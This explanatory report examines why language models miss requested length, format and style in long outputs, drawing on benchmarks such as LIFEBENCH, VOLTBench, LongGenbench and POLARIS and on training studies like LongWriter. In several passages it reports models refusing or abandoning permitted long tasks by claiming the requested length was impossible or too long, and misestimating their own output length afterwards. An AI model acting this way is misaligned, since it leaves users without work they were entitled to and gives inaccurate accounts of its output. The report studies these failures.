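# Why prompts fail to hold length, format and style in long language-model outputs

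## How a model receives an instruction and decides when to stop

A large language model is a program that continues text. When a user gives it a request, it produces an answer, which may run from one word to many pages. Users often set constraints, which are requirements on the answer's length, format or style. Models break constraints that look easy to meet, most of all in long texts. They stop early, leave out sections that the user asked for, or begin in the requested style and end in their usual one.

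A user could ask a model for a 5,000-word report in 20 numbered sections, in short plain sentences, without bullet points. A human writer might find this tedious but hardly difficult. Researchers disagree about why models get it wrong, and their explanations point to different stages of the writing process, so the report describes that process first.

### One token at a time

Models read and write tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again on the text that is now one token longer. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the result as a product. For an answer made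 of the tokens x₁ to xₙ:

p(x₁ … xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | prompt, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each factor includes the prompt and everything the model has written up to that point. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for steering output, uses the same formula with a "control condition" added to each factor. When a user simply types "write 5,000 words", that condition is only a few more tokens in the prompt. In English, 5,000 words is roughly 6,500 tokens, and the request can affect the report only by changing the probabilities as the model chooses each one.

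The software can pick the next token by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or by sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. In sampling, a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. With sampling, the same prompt gives a different report on each run.

Neither method changes a token after producing it, a point Baptista and colleagues stress for the greedy case. If section 3 of the report runs to 400 words when its share was 250, it stays at 400, and only later sections can make up the difference. A model can revise by writing a second version with the first one in its prompt. Reasoning models use the same procedure to write working notes before the answer, and later tokens depend on any plan or running tally in those notes.

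Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when choosing the next one. Each token is represented as a list of numbers. At the current position, the model computes a "query" from that list and compares it with a "key" computed from each earlier position. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one and mixes the information from the earlier positions in those proportions. It repeats this many times, in layers, using different comparisons learned in training. The comparison alone ignores word order, so designers add information about position, often based on how far apart two tokens are. Because the model compares against every earlier position, the words "without bullet points" are still directly available at word 4,800, provided the whole text fits in the context window, the maximum amount a model can take in at once. They may get little weight there, however,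 because thousands of the model's own tokens now share the same total. One of the main explanations of failure in long texts is based on this sharing of weight.

### The end token

The loop stops when the model emits the end token, a special token in its vocabulary. Like any other token, the end token has a probability at every step. No separate counter stops the loop when the length reaches 5,000. For the 20-section report, the end token has to stay improbable at the end of each of the first 19 sections, where a report could reasonably finish, and then become probable after the last. If it had even a 5% chance at each of those 19 points and none anywhere else, only 38% of runs would reach section 20.

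A model can fail to stop because training has lowered the probability of a single token. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines end tokens in several model families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, often stops with a different token from the chat model built from it. In Qwen3, the base model usually ends with an end-of-document marker and the chat model with an end-of-turn marker. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 base model on its own answers to mathematics problems while a larger Qwen3 chat model scored each token. The chat model gave the end-of-document marker little probability, so training lowered the small model's probability of producing it at the end of an answer from about 0.8 to nearly zero. The small model gave the end-of-turn marker a probability of around one in a hundred billion, so it almost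 never tried that marker and hardly learned to use it. It could still solve the problems, but its answers grew until many reached the limit of 7,168 tokens, often with the correct solution near the start and repetition after it. When the researchers scored the two markers as the same act of stopping, most of the problem went away.

Training can also have the opposite effect. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captions, describes earlier findings of translation systems that stopped too soon and captioning systems that continued too long.

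A text can also end because something outside the model cuts it off. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for an answer that the model ended itself, one that hit the token limit in the developer's request, and one that filled the context window. A report that breaks off mid-sentence in section 14 has probably hit a limit. If the report comes to a neat conclusion there instead, the model ended it, and only then does the early ending bear on whether the model follows a length instruction.

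Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found that a model's internal state after reading the prompt carries information about how long the answer will be. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested this with a linear probe, a simple weighted sum fitted to the internal state. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, mostly on questions with fairly short answers. Before the first token of the answer, the probe's error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the error from guessing the same typical length every time. In the case they checked, Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the length and wording of the prompt alone gave about half of that improvement, so the probe may partly be detecting the type of question and the length of answer it usually gets. But when they pushed the same model's internal state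 along the direction the probe had found, its answers became longer or shorter accordingly, which suggests that the information helps determine how long the answer is.

### Four ways to impose a constraint

Most users first try an instruction, a requirement stated in words in the prompt. An example is "Write 5,000 words in 20 numbered sections, in short plain sentences, without bullet points." This type of instruction is an explicit constraint prompt, because it states the required properties outright, two of them as numbers.

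A user can instead paste in a demonstration, such as a finished report of the right length and style on another subject, for the model to imitate. Adapting to a task from the prompt alone, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, made the method famous. It typically used 10 to 100 short demonstrations per prompt, such as a question with its answer. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, too few for even one 5,000-word report. Today's windows hold many such reports, but the model still has to work out which features of the example matter. If the example is a 20-section report on harbour dredging, the model has to infer that it should copy the number of sections but not the subject.

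Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects a large set of example reports with the desired length and format, and the model learns to reproduce them. Brown and colleagues say this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reports and gets higher scores for better ones. A short program can compute much of the score by counting words, sections and bullets. After enough of either kind of training, the model might produce such reports without any instruction.

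The last option, decoding control, changes the probabilities of next tokens while the model writes, without changing the prompt or the weights. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) describes the usual technique, token masking. Before each token is chosen, a program checks the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. For the report, a mask could forbid the bullet character at the start of a line, and forbid the end token until a program has counted 5,000 words. This guarantees that the text has no bullets and that it reaches 5,000 words unless an outside limit cuts it off.

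It is less certain what the model will write in place of a blocked token. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that no word may exceed five characters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then has no sensible way to continue. Blocking the end token has a similar weakness. If the report has run out of content at 3,000 words, the mask still forces the model to write 2,000 more. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a gentler system that controls length by reweighting the candidate tokens instead of banning some of them outright.

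Other papers classify these methods slightly differently. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) divides work on length control into fine-tuning, changes made while the model writes, and prompting, which includes both instructions and demonstrations. Liang and colleagues add the editing of a model's internal state as it writes, which is what Merzouk and colleagues did with their probe direction. Like a mask, this editing is applied from outside and doesn't change the weights.

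### Constraints that one choice settles, and constraints that need tracking

Length and format are easier to check than style, because a program can count words and sections. *COLLIE* (2023), a system for generating test constraints, expresses many of them as a count or a position at some level of the text, such as requiring every sentence to have exactly 50 characters or the third word to be "happy". A style instruction such as "plain" has no such formula, and checking it usually takes a human reader or another model. Liang and colleagues draw a similar line between "hard" control, which covers structure, vocabulary and length, and "soft" control, which covers things like tone and style.

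The explanations that follow depend more on whether the model can satisfy a constraint by getting each local choice right or must keep track of something until the end. The example request contains both kinds of constraint.

| Requirement | Kind | What it takes to comply |
|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | Format | The right choice at the start of each line |
| Plain words | Style | The right choice at each word |
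| Short sentences | Style | Tracking within one sentence |
| Numbered sections | Format | The number of the previous section |
| Exactly 20 sections | Format | Tracking to the end, then stopping |
| 5,000 words in total | Length | Tracking to the end, then stopping |

The form of a length constraint also matters. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test of length instructions, separates "equal to", "at most" and "at least" constraints. A model can satisfy "at most 5,000 words" by writing 200, so meeting such a limit is weak evidence that it can control length.

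Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, offers evidence that constraints are harder to hold when they need sustained tracking. She gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, short writing tasks with one to twelve constraints each, drawn from 36 types. She scored each constraint both as a strict pass or fail and with partial credit, so 48 words against a target of 50 fails but earns about 0.96. Where the partial score is high and the pass rate low, she infers that the model understood the constraint but failed to hold it. The gap between the two scores is only a rough guide, because it depends on how generously the checker grades a near miss. Constraints that need sustained tracking degraded fastest as she added more constraints, and with each addition, structural constraints lost about twice as large a share of their starting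 pass rate as vocabulary constraints did. The texts were very short, with word targets of 40 to 60.

### Never, no longer, or not every time

Adherence is the degree to which an output meets its constraints. It can be low for different reasons, and readers often can't tell which from a single average.

Suppose a model writes a 20-section report ten times, and we check each section for short sentences. In one scenario, all ten reports keep to short sentences through section 10 and then stop. This is drift, a fall in adherence as the output or conversation gets longer. In a second scenario, five reports keep to short sentences throughout and five never do. In both scenarios, 50% of the sections have short sentences. Scoring whole reports as pass or fail separates the two, because no reports pass in the first and five pass in the second. But drift then gets the same score as a third scenario,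 in which no section of any report has short sentences. To tell all three apart, a study has to run the same prompt several times and record where in the text each violation falls.

The three kinds of failure need different explanations. A constraint that the model never meets may be beyond its ability or may conflict with a strong habit. With drift, the model has shown that it can comply, but something changes as the text grows. If it complies only on some runs, it can produce the wanted behaviour but is not likely enough to do so, and trying again may be sufficient. Some constraints, such as a total word count, cannot drift in the ordinary sense because they are settled only when the text ends, though compliance with a budget of 250 words per section can slip gradually.

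Many studies are not designed to make these distinctions. Vasileva used greedy decoding, which suits her question but does not measure variation between samples. Merzouk and colleagues measured this variation in short answers, with no length instruction. They sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each school mathematics problem, and an answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens on average.

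In this literature, "long-form" can mean anything from one paragraph to 100,000 words. Zhang and colleagues alone use targets from 16 to 8,192 words, with an extension to about 32,000. Keeping a format for 300 words does not involve most of the difficulties of keeping it through a 20-section report, so the sections below give the text length, date and models for each result.

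## How large the failures are

Most published measurements concern length, the easiest constraint to check. Two benchmarks also check whether a model writes every section and follows instructions for particular sections. They mainly test models from 2024 and 2025. Measurements of style within a single long text are even rarer.

### Exact word counts

Zhang and colleagues built LIFEBENCH from 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese: 120 questions to answer, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long texts to summarise. They combined each task with ten target lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of length instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), for a total of 10,800 items. In 2025 they tested 26 models on these items, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

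Their first measure, Length Deviation (LD), is the miss as a fraction of the target:

LD = (words delivered − words requested) / words requested

Misses in opposite directions cancel out in an average. One text that is 50% too long and another that is 50% too short would look perfect together. The second measure, Length Score (LS), avoids this by turning each miss into a number between 0 and 100. For exact targets:

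LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the text is too short

LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) otherwise

If a model writes 4,096 words when the user asked for 8,192, LD is −0.5 and LS is 100 × e^(−2.5), or about 8. If it writes 12,288 words, it misses by the same amount, but LS is about 37. Zhang and colleagues made the score fall more slowly for texts that are too long because a user can delete the surplus. A text scores 60 when it is about 10% too short or 26% too long.

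On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models had an average score below 60. The other three were o3-mini (75.4), Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode (61.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). GPT-4o scored 49.1. These averages give short targets as much weight as long ones, and the models did much better on the short ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 70 on every target up to 128 words, then fell from 81 at 256 words to 37 at 2,048. o3-mini stayed above 70 up to 2,048 words. At 4,096 words and beyond, no model consistently scored above 40, which is the score for a text 18% too short or 46% too long. The 5,000-word report used as an example above falls in this range.

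"At most" targets were far easier. Nineteen models scored above 90 on them, including GPT-4o at 97.0, while only six did so on "at least" targets. We would expect this pattern from models that tend to write too little when the target is long.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or roughly its maximum output if that was lower. Seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, met the target in the longest 10% of their answers, and two met it in the longest 25%. Most of the models that missed the target stopped far below their token limits, so those limits do not explain their shortfall.

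Long inputs also lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues trimmed source texts to under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000 words, or more than 5,000 words, and asked the models to continue them. For 21 of the 26 models, the score fell as the input grew. The largest fall was 13.6 points, for LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B, a small model fine-tuned to write long texts. Summarising sources of 10,000 to 15,000 words was the lowest-scoring type of task for 19 models. Summarising may be a poor fit for long targets, though, since an 8,192-word summary of a 10,000-word text shortens it by less than a fifth. The continuation test doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that users who paste in a long background document should expect somewhat worse length control.

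### Reasoning models

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow length instructions best, and o3-mini leads by a wide margin. But their results include no version of o3-mini without reasoning, so its lead could come from something else in its training. Six other models allow a closer comparison because the results include versions with and without reasoning. The table gives their results on exact targets. The deviation is the average size of the miss, ignoring its direction.

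| Pair (without → with reasoning) | Length Score | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → thinking mode | 55.4 → 61.3 | 30% → 33% |
| Qwen3-235B → thinking mode | 52.1 → 57.7 | 22% → 23% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro → Thinking-Pro | 48.7 → 50.6 | 23% → 29% |
| Qwen3-32B → thinking mode | 57.6 → 57.8 | 19% → 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 48.4 → 44.0 | 36% → 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 54.3 → 47.7 | 27% → 36% |

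The score rises in four of the six pairs, though by only 0.2 points in one of them, and falls in the other two. The average across all six barely changes, from 52.8 to 53.2. The average deviation gets worse in every pair.

A model's score and its average deviation can rise together because the score is nearly the same for a large miss and a very large one. Reasoning may produce more near-hits and also a few much larger misses. The near-hits fit what Zhang and colleagues saw in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working notes. The model drafted an answer, counted its words and revised it, which helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones. On this evidence, reasoning is not a general fix for missed lengths, at least in models from early 2025.

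### Early stops and skipped sections

In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt five times to separate constant failures from occasional ones. Their benchmark, VOLTBench, consists of requests for 5 to 500 sections of a text such as a story, a diary or a library of Python functions, with a minimum length for each section. The longest requests are for about 100,000 words.

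They measure volatility, meaning how much the length varies between runs of the same prompt, in two ways. The length standard deviation is the spread in words. The length variation coefficient is that spread divided by the mean length, which allows comparison between short and long texts. A third measure, mean length accuracy, compares the mean length with the target:

Accuracy = 100 × (1 − |mean length − target| / target), with a floor of zero

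Two runs of 4,000 and 6,000 words against a target of 5,000 would have an accuracy of 100 but a variation coefficient of 20%, so judging length control requires both numbers.

The table gives results for a 100-section task. The accuracy scores imply a target of about 20,000 words.

| Model | Mean words | Variation coefficient | Mean sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 2.0 |
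| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 4.3 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 1,291 | 55.5% | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 20.7 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 45.0 |

All of these models fell far short, but some were more consistent than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most consistent and also the worst, producing two sections on every run. Falcon3-Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture from the others and does not use attention, varied widely, with a mean of 40.8 sections and a standard deviation of 41.7. Since no run can have fewer than zero sections, at least one must have had more than 80, while others had very few. Rerunning the prompt might therefore help with Falcon3-Mamba-7B on this task, but not with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

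Models failed on about half of the requests for up to 50 sections, and He and colleagues report that none completed the longer requests as instructed. They describe two common failures. Sometimes a model stops early. Asked for 40 sections, it might write 10 and close with a remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful." Other times it writes the first several sections in order and then skips to the last one.

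Skipping is harder to explain than stopping. A model that stops after section 10 has given the end token too high a probability too soon. If it jumps from section 10 to section 40 instead, it still follows part of the plan, because it writes the right final section before stopping, but it has failed to track its position in the sequence. He and colleagues link both patterns to changes in the model's attention to the prompt and reduce both with a form of decoding control.

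In LIFEBENCH, Zhang and colleagues found that some answers ended prematurely or said that the requested length was impossible. Together these made up more than 10% of answers, on average, when the target was 8,192 words.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, where the length of the solution can be calculated in advance. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the hardest version tested, with 12 disks, needed 4,095. All the problems fitted within the models' token limits, yet some models gave up because the solution would supposedly be too long. This accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. When asked afterwards how many tokens the answer had taken, models overestimated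 by about 24% in cases where their output had raised concerns about length, and underestimated by about 19% in the rest.

These figures come from lists of puzzle moves, not reports, and they are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often each model failed. They do show that a short output can come from a wrong judgment about what will fit. The large difference between two versions of Claude Sonnet also suggests that developers can change this behaviour.

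### Instructions for one section among many

A user may want section 7 to mention a particular law or every fifth section to end with a summary. Such requests test whether an instruction at the top of the prompt still has an effect thousands of words later.

He and colleagues required selected sections to begin with a given letter, contain a given keyword and keep to a given theme. Most models managed this in texts of 5 to 50 sections. Beyond 100 sections, the number of correct sections levelled off. In the 500-section task, 100 sections had these requirements, and no model got more than 40 of them right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections in the 500-section task than in the 200-section one. LongWriter, the model trained for long output, failed at every length.

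A section can be missing from those 40 because the model wrote it wrongly or never wrote it. The second benchmark, *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025), separates the two cases. It asked for texts of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, such as a diary for every week or every day of a year, or a floor-by-floor plan of a skyscraper. (An unrelated 2024 benchmark of the same name tests long answers to chains of existing questions.) Each prompt contained single, range and periodic instructions. For the skyscraper, these might require a gym on floor 34, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th.

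Wu and colleagues report three percentages. The completion rate is the share of requested sections that the model wrote at all. The other two scores cover only sections with a special instruction. One is the share correct among such sections that the model wrote, and the other is the share correct among all such sections it should have written. The table shows selected models, with the 16,000-token result followed by the 32,000-token result.

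| Model | Sections written | Correct, of those written | Correct, of all required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% → 77.6% | 23.4% → 28.9% | 22.0% → 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.3% → 63.1% | 34.4% → 43.3% | 29.2% → 26.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8% → 48.2% | 25.7% → 35.4% | 20.4% → 15.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.3% → 66.2% | 29.7% → 34.4% | 27.1% → 21.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% (16K only) | 34.8% | 33.4% |
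| GPT-4o | 67.2% (16K only) | 42.9% | 24.4% |

Scores were low throughout. GPT-4o mini had the best overall result at 16,000 tokens, but it followed only a third of the special instructions. The larger GPT-4o did worse overall because it wrote fewer of the sections, often giving a few examples instead of the whole text.

Wu and colleagues tested 11 models at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. At the longer length, the share of correct sections among those written rose for all 11 models. But the completion rate fell for 10 of them, as did the share of correct sections among all those required. The longer task therefore went worse because the models left out more sections, rather than because the sections they wrote were worse.

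Another result in the same paper seems to contradict this. When Wu and colleagues plotted accuracy against position in the text, it began to fall after about 4,000 tokens and was much lower by 16,000. The two findings can both be true because a model that stops early is scored only on its early sections, where adherence is highest, and this raises its average. The longer tasks also differ in content, with 365 daily diary entries replacing 52 weekly ones, so comparing them with the shorter tasks doesn't isolate the effect of length. The curve by position is better evidence of drift, although early stopping could add to the decline if missing sections count as errors.

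Periodic instructions were the hardest of the three kinds, and single instructions the easiest. This agrees with Vasileva's finding on very short texts, since an instruction such as "every four weeks starting from week 10" requires the model to keep track of where it is in the text. Wu and colleagues also saw marked repetition in about 45% of the long outputs. Like Vasileva, they did not measure variation between runs.

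### Length in the models of 2026

Newer models come much closer to long targets. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models for stories of 1,000 to 12,000 words, with 30 prompts in each of six length bands. The table gives the average ratio of delivered to requested words for five of them, where 1.00 is an exact match.

| Model | 1,000–2,000 | 3,000–4,000 | 6,000–8,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
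|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.26 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

If every story from Claude Opus 4.6 in the longest band had been 9% too long, its Length Score there would be about 84. In 2025, no model in LIFEBENCH consistently scored above 40 on targets of that size. The improvement is large, although this comparison overstates it, because stories that are too long and too short partly cancel in an average ratio, and because creative writing was the highest-scoring task for many models in LIFEBENCH.

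Some models still write too little. In the longest band, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote little more than half of the requested words, and Gemma 4 31B wrote about a third. GPT-5.4, by contrast, overshot the requested length by half on short stories.

The output limit may have affected some results in the longest band. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models were limited to 16,384 output tokens, and a 12,000-word story takes about 15,600. GPT-5.4's stories in the previous band ran 20% over target on average. At that rate, a story with a 12,000-word target would hit the limit, which may explain why the model's ratio drops to 0.94 in the longest band. Gemini 3.1 Pro's visible stories were well below the limit on average, so the limit is less likely to explain its shortfall, unless hidden reasoning used much of the allowance.

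*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) gives a rough idea of the change at greater lengths. The researchers prompted GPT models to write texts in 20 parts, with a total target of 200,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini's essays averaged about 28,000 characters and GPT-5's about 313,000. English has roughly four characters to a token, so GPT-5 wrote about 78,000 tokens, eleven times as much as GPT-4o mini but well under half the target. Because the models wrote in parts, these totals are weak evidence of how much either would write in a single reply.

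The most recent figures, from October 2026, concern a maximum length. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a packet of military planning documents and asked in the prompt for an analysis of no more than 3,000 words. Of the 660 briefs in their main comparison, 289 (44%) exceeded the limit.

The models differed widely in how often they exceeded the limit. GPT-6 Astra stayed under it in all 50 of its briefs, with lengths between 2,146 and 2,504 words. Claude Opus 5 exceeded it in 27 of 30, once with 7,069 words. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it every time and averaged 5,239 words. Seven models never went over, and eleven went over in more than half of their briefs. Newer or stronger models were not reliably better at staying under the limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 never exceeded it, while Claude Opus 5, which scored well above both on the content of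 its briefs, nearly always did.

These results seem at odds with LIFEBENCH, where most models scored above 90 on "at most" targets. Scoring explains part of the difference. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted every brief above 3,000 words as over the limit, though many exceeded it only slightly. GLM-5.3, for example, exceeded the limit in 21 of 30 briefs but averaged only 3,155 words. A graded score would deduct very little for a miss of that size. The task also encourages long answers, because it names twelve kinds of analysis to include and the source documents run to as many as 243,000 characters. Without the limit, GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged 7,084 words, three times as many as with it. A maximum is harder to meet when a model would otherwise write more than twice that length than when its answer would be short anyway.

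In the same experiment, the researchers ran five models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. High effort made the average brief longer in all five but did not change how often any of them exceeded the limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it in all 30 briefs at either setting, and the other four never did.

### Drift in style

Few studies have directly measured style drift within a single long output. A good study would track a feature such as sentence length or the share of stock phrases through the text and compare the result with human writing of the same length.

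Model drift needs to be compared with human drift because people's style also shifts within a text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) finds that style can differ by a statistically significant amount between the first and second parts of human-written texts. A model whose style shifts between section 2 and section 18 might be drifting no more than a person would. The shift is a failure if it breaks the user's instruction or is larger than the shift in comparable human texts.

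*Lost in Stories* (2026) measures a related problem by counting contradictions in machine-written stories, such as a character whose details change. The number of contradictions rises roughly linearly with the length of the story, though the correlation was much stronger for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.97) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48). A constant error rate would produce this pattern, since a text that is twice as long has twice as many places to go wrong. The result therefore shows that longer stories contain more errors, but not that the writing gets worse towards the end.

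The other comes from Rajendhran and colleagues, who had GPT-5.4 grade each story on points including voice, generic language and structural drift. Human stories scored 68.1 on average at 1,000 to 4,000 words and 71.4 at 8,000 to 12,000. Over the same range, the average for GPT-5.4's own stories fell from 76.9 to 59.5, and for Claude Opus 4.6's from 66.4 to 52.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores hardly changed, but in the longest band it wrote little more than half the requested length. Gemma 4 31B likewise stayed fairly coherent by writing short stories. Because the grades cover whole stories and mix style with plot and character, we can't tell from them where in a text the voice changes. Some of the longest stories may also have lost points because the token limit cut off their endings.

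## The view that training fixes how long and in what manner a model writes

In pre-training, a chat model learns to continue all kinds of text, including whole books. In post-training, it learns to answer requests, first through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then, usually, through training that rewards better answers. On this view, post-training gives the model a default length and manner of writing. Instructions can move it away from these defaults, but not far beyond what its training examples covered.

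### A ceiling that follows the training data

The view comes from *LongWriter*, by Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They noticed that models could read more than 100,000 tokens but rarely wrote more than 2,000 words. They asked eight models for texts such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire, at six lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words. Output levelled off at around 2,000 words for all eight, and token limits did not cause this. For requests above 10,000 words, the average output became shorter because the models refused more often.

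Bai and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning examples limit how long a model writes. They took GLM-4-9B, a pre-trained model with 9 billion parameters, and 180,000 of the examples that its developers had used to make a chat model. For each of three length caps, they removed the answers above the cap, trained the model on the rest, and asked it for texts of 500 to 4,000 words.

| Longest answer left in the training data | Share of examples left | Longest output after training |
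|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

All three models began from the same pre-trained weights, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning data. The last two rows are the most convincing, because the training sets for those models differ by only about 2% of the examples, yet the longest output doubles. The first row is harder to interpret, because a 500-word cap removes more than a quarter of the data and probably some whole types of task. The experiment also covers only one small pre-trained model.

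It does offer a simple explanation for the 2,000-word ceiling. Only about 180 of the 180,000 examples had longer answers.

The researchers then added long examples. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words, each from a plan and one paragraph at a time, and mixed these with the 180,000 ordinary examples. Their length score is 100 when a text matches the target length exactly and falls linearly to zero at a third of the target or four times the target. On targets of 4,000 to 20,000 words, GLM-4-9B scored 0 without the long examples and 80.3 with them. On targets of 500 to 2,000 words, its score hardly changed (77.8 and 75.6).

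The new ceiling was between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Fewer than 100 of the added texts had 20,000 words or more, so the ceiling was again close to the length at which examples became scarce.

### Stopping as a habit

A toy calculation shows how a default length learned in training could keep a model from following a length instruction. If the model has a 2.5% chance of ending its text after any given sentence, its texts will average 1/0.025 = 40 sentences, or about 500 words. A 5,000-word report needs about 400 sentences, and the chance of getting that far at that rate is 0.975⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 25,000.

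If an instruction cuts the chance of stopping after each sentence from 2.5% to 0.25%, the average length rises to 400 sentences, but only 37% of runs get that far. For 90% of runs to reach sentence 400, the chance has to fall almost a hundredfold, to about 0.026%, and stay there. If it returned to 2.5% for just 40 sentences in the middle of the report, about 64% of the runs that had reached that point would end within those sentences.

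Zhang and colleagues tested for this effect in four models by varying only the requested length and measuring the end token's probability. In Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, texts were longer when this probability was lower, for targets of up to 2,048 words. At the longest targets, the pattern did not hold in any of the four models and often reversed. We would expect this if an instruction can suppress the end token only within a familiar range of lengths, though the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

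Real models stop at more consistent lengths than they would if they stopped at random. With a constant chance of stopping, the standard deviation of their output lengths would be nearly as large as the mean. In the repeated runs by He and colleagues, it was between 2% and 56% of the mean, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped after two sections every time. It seems more likely that models learn to produce a complete short answer, and that the end token becomes probable once that answer has reached its conclusion.

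If training fixes how long and in what manner a model writes, preventing the model from producing its end token early should not be enough to get a good long text. Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, tried to get longer outputs by changing decoding settings such as the minimum number of tokens. Human ratings of the texts fell sharply beyond 2,000 words. A model therefore has to learn how to fill a long text as well as when to end it.

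### How little long data is needed

Models seem to learn this quickly. In *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the 6,000 long examples from LongWriter and found that 71% of the requests did not state a length. They removed these, along with examples whose answers missed the stated length by a wide margin, which left only 666.

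They used these to fine-tune models that had already been through post-training. On the same 100-point length score, Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 48.9 to 70.4 after training on the 666 examples alone, and to 75.6 with about 13,000 ordinary examples added. With all 6,000 long examples and 6,000 ordinary ones, it reached only 52.8. Its writing quality, as graded by GPT-4o, fell slightly in every case.

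The chat version of GLM-4-9B raised its score from 52.8 to 77.4, almost level with the LongWriter version's 78.6. Its training used less than 4% as many examples as LongWriter's, counting repeated passes over the data. It needed fewer partly because it was already a finished chat model, whereas Bai and colleagues also had to teach theirs to answer requests.

A few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model to write a coherent 5,000-word text. More probably, the model could already do most of this, and the examples changed what it does by default when asked for a long text. Similarly, GPT-4o wrote about 2,000 words in a single reply but about 20,000 when Bai and colleagues asked for one paragraph at a time.

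Quan and colleagues went further and used no long texts from outside the model. Their method, Self-Lengthen, starts with two copies of the same chat model. One copy writes an answer. The other expands the first half of that answer to roughly the length of the whole. It then expands the second half, using most of the first expansion as a guide. After up to three such rounds, the researchers discard repetitive or unfinished texts. They train the first copy to write the longer version directly and the second to produce it from the shorter one. The cycle then repeats with both improved copies.

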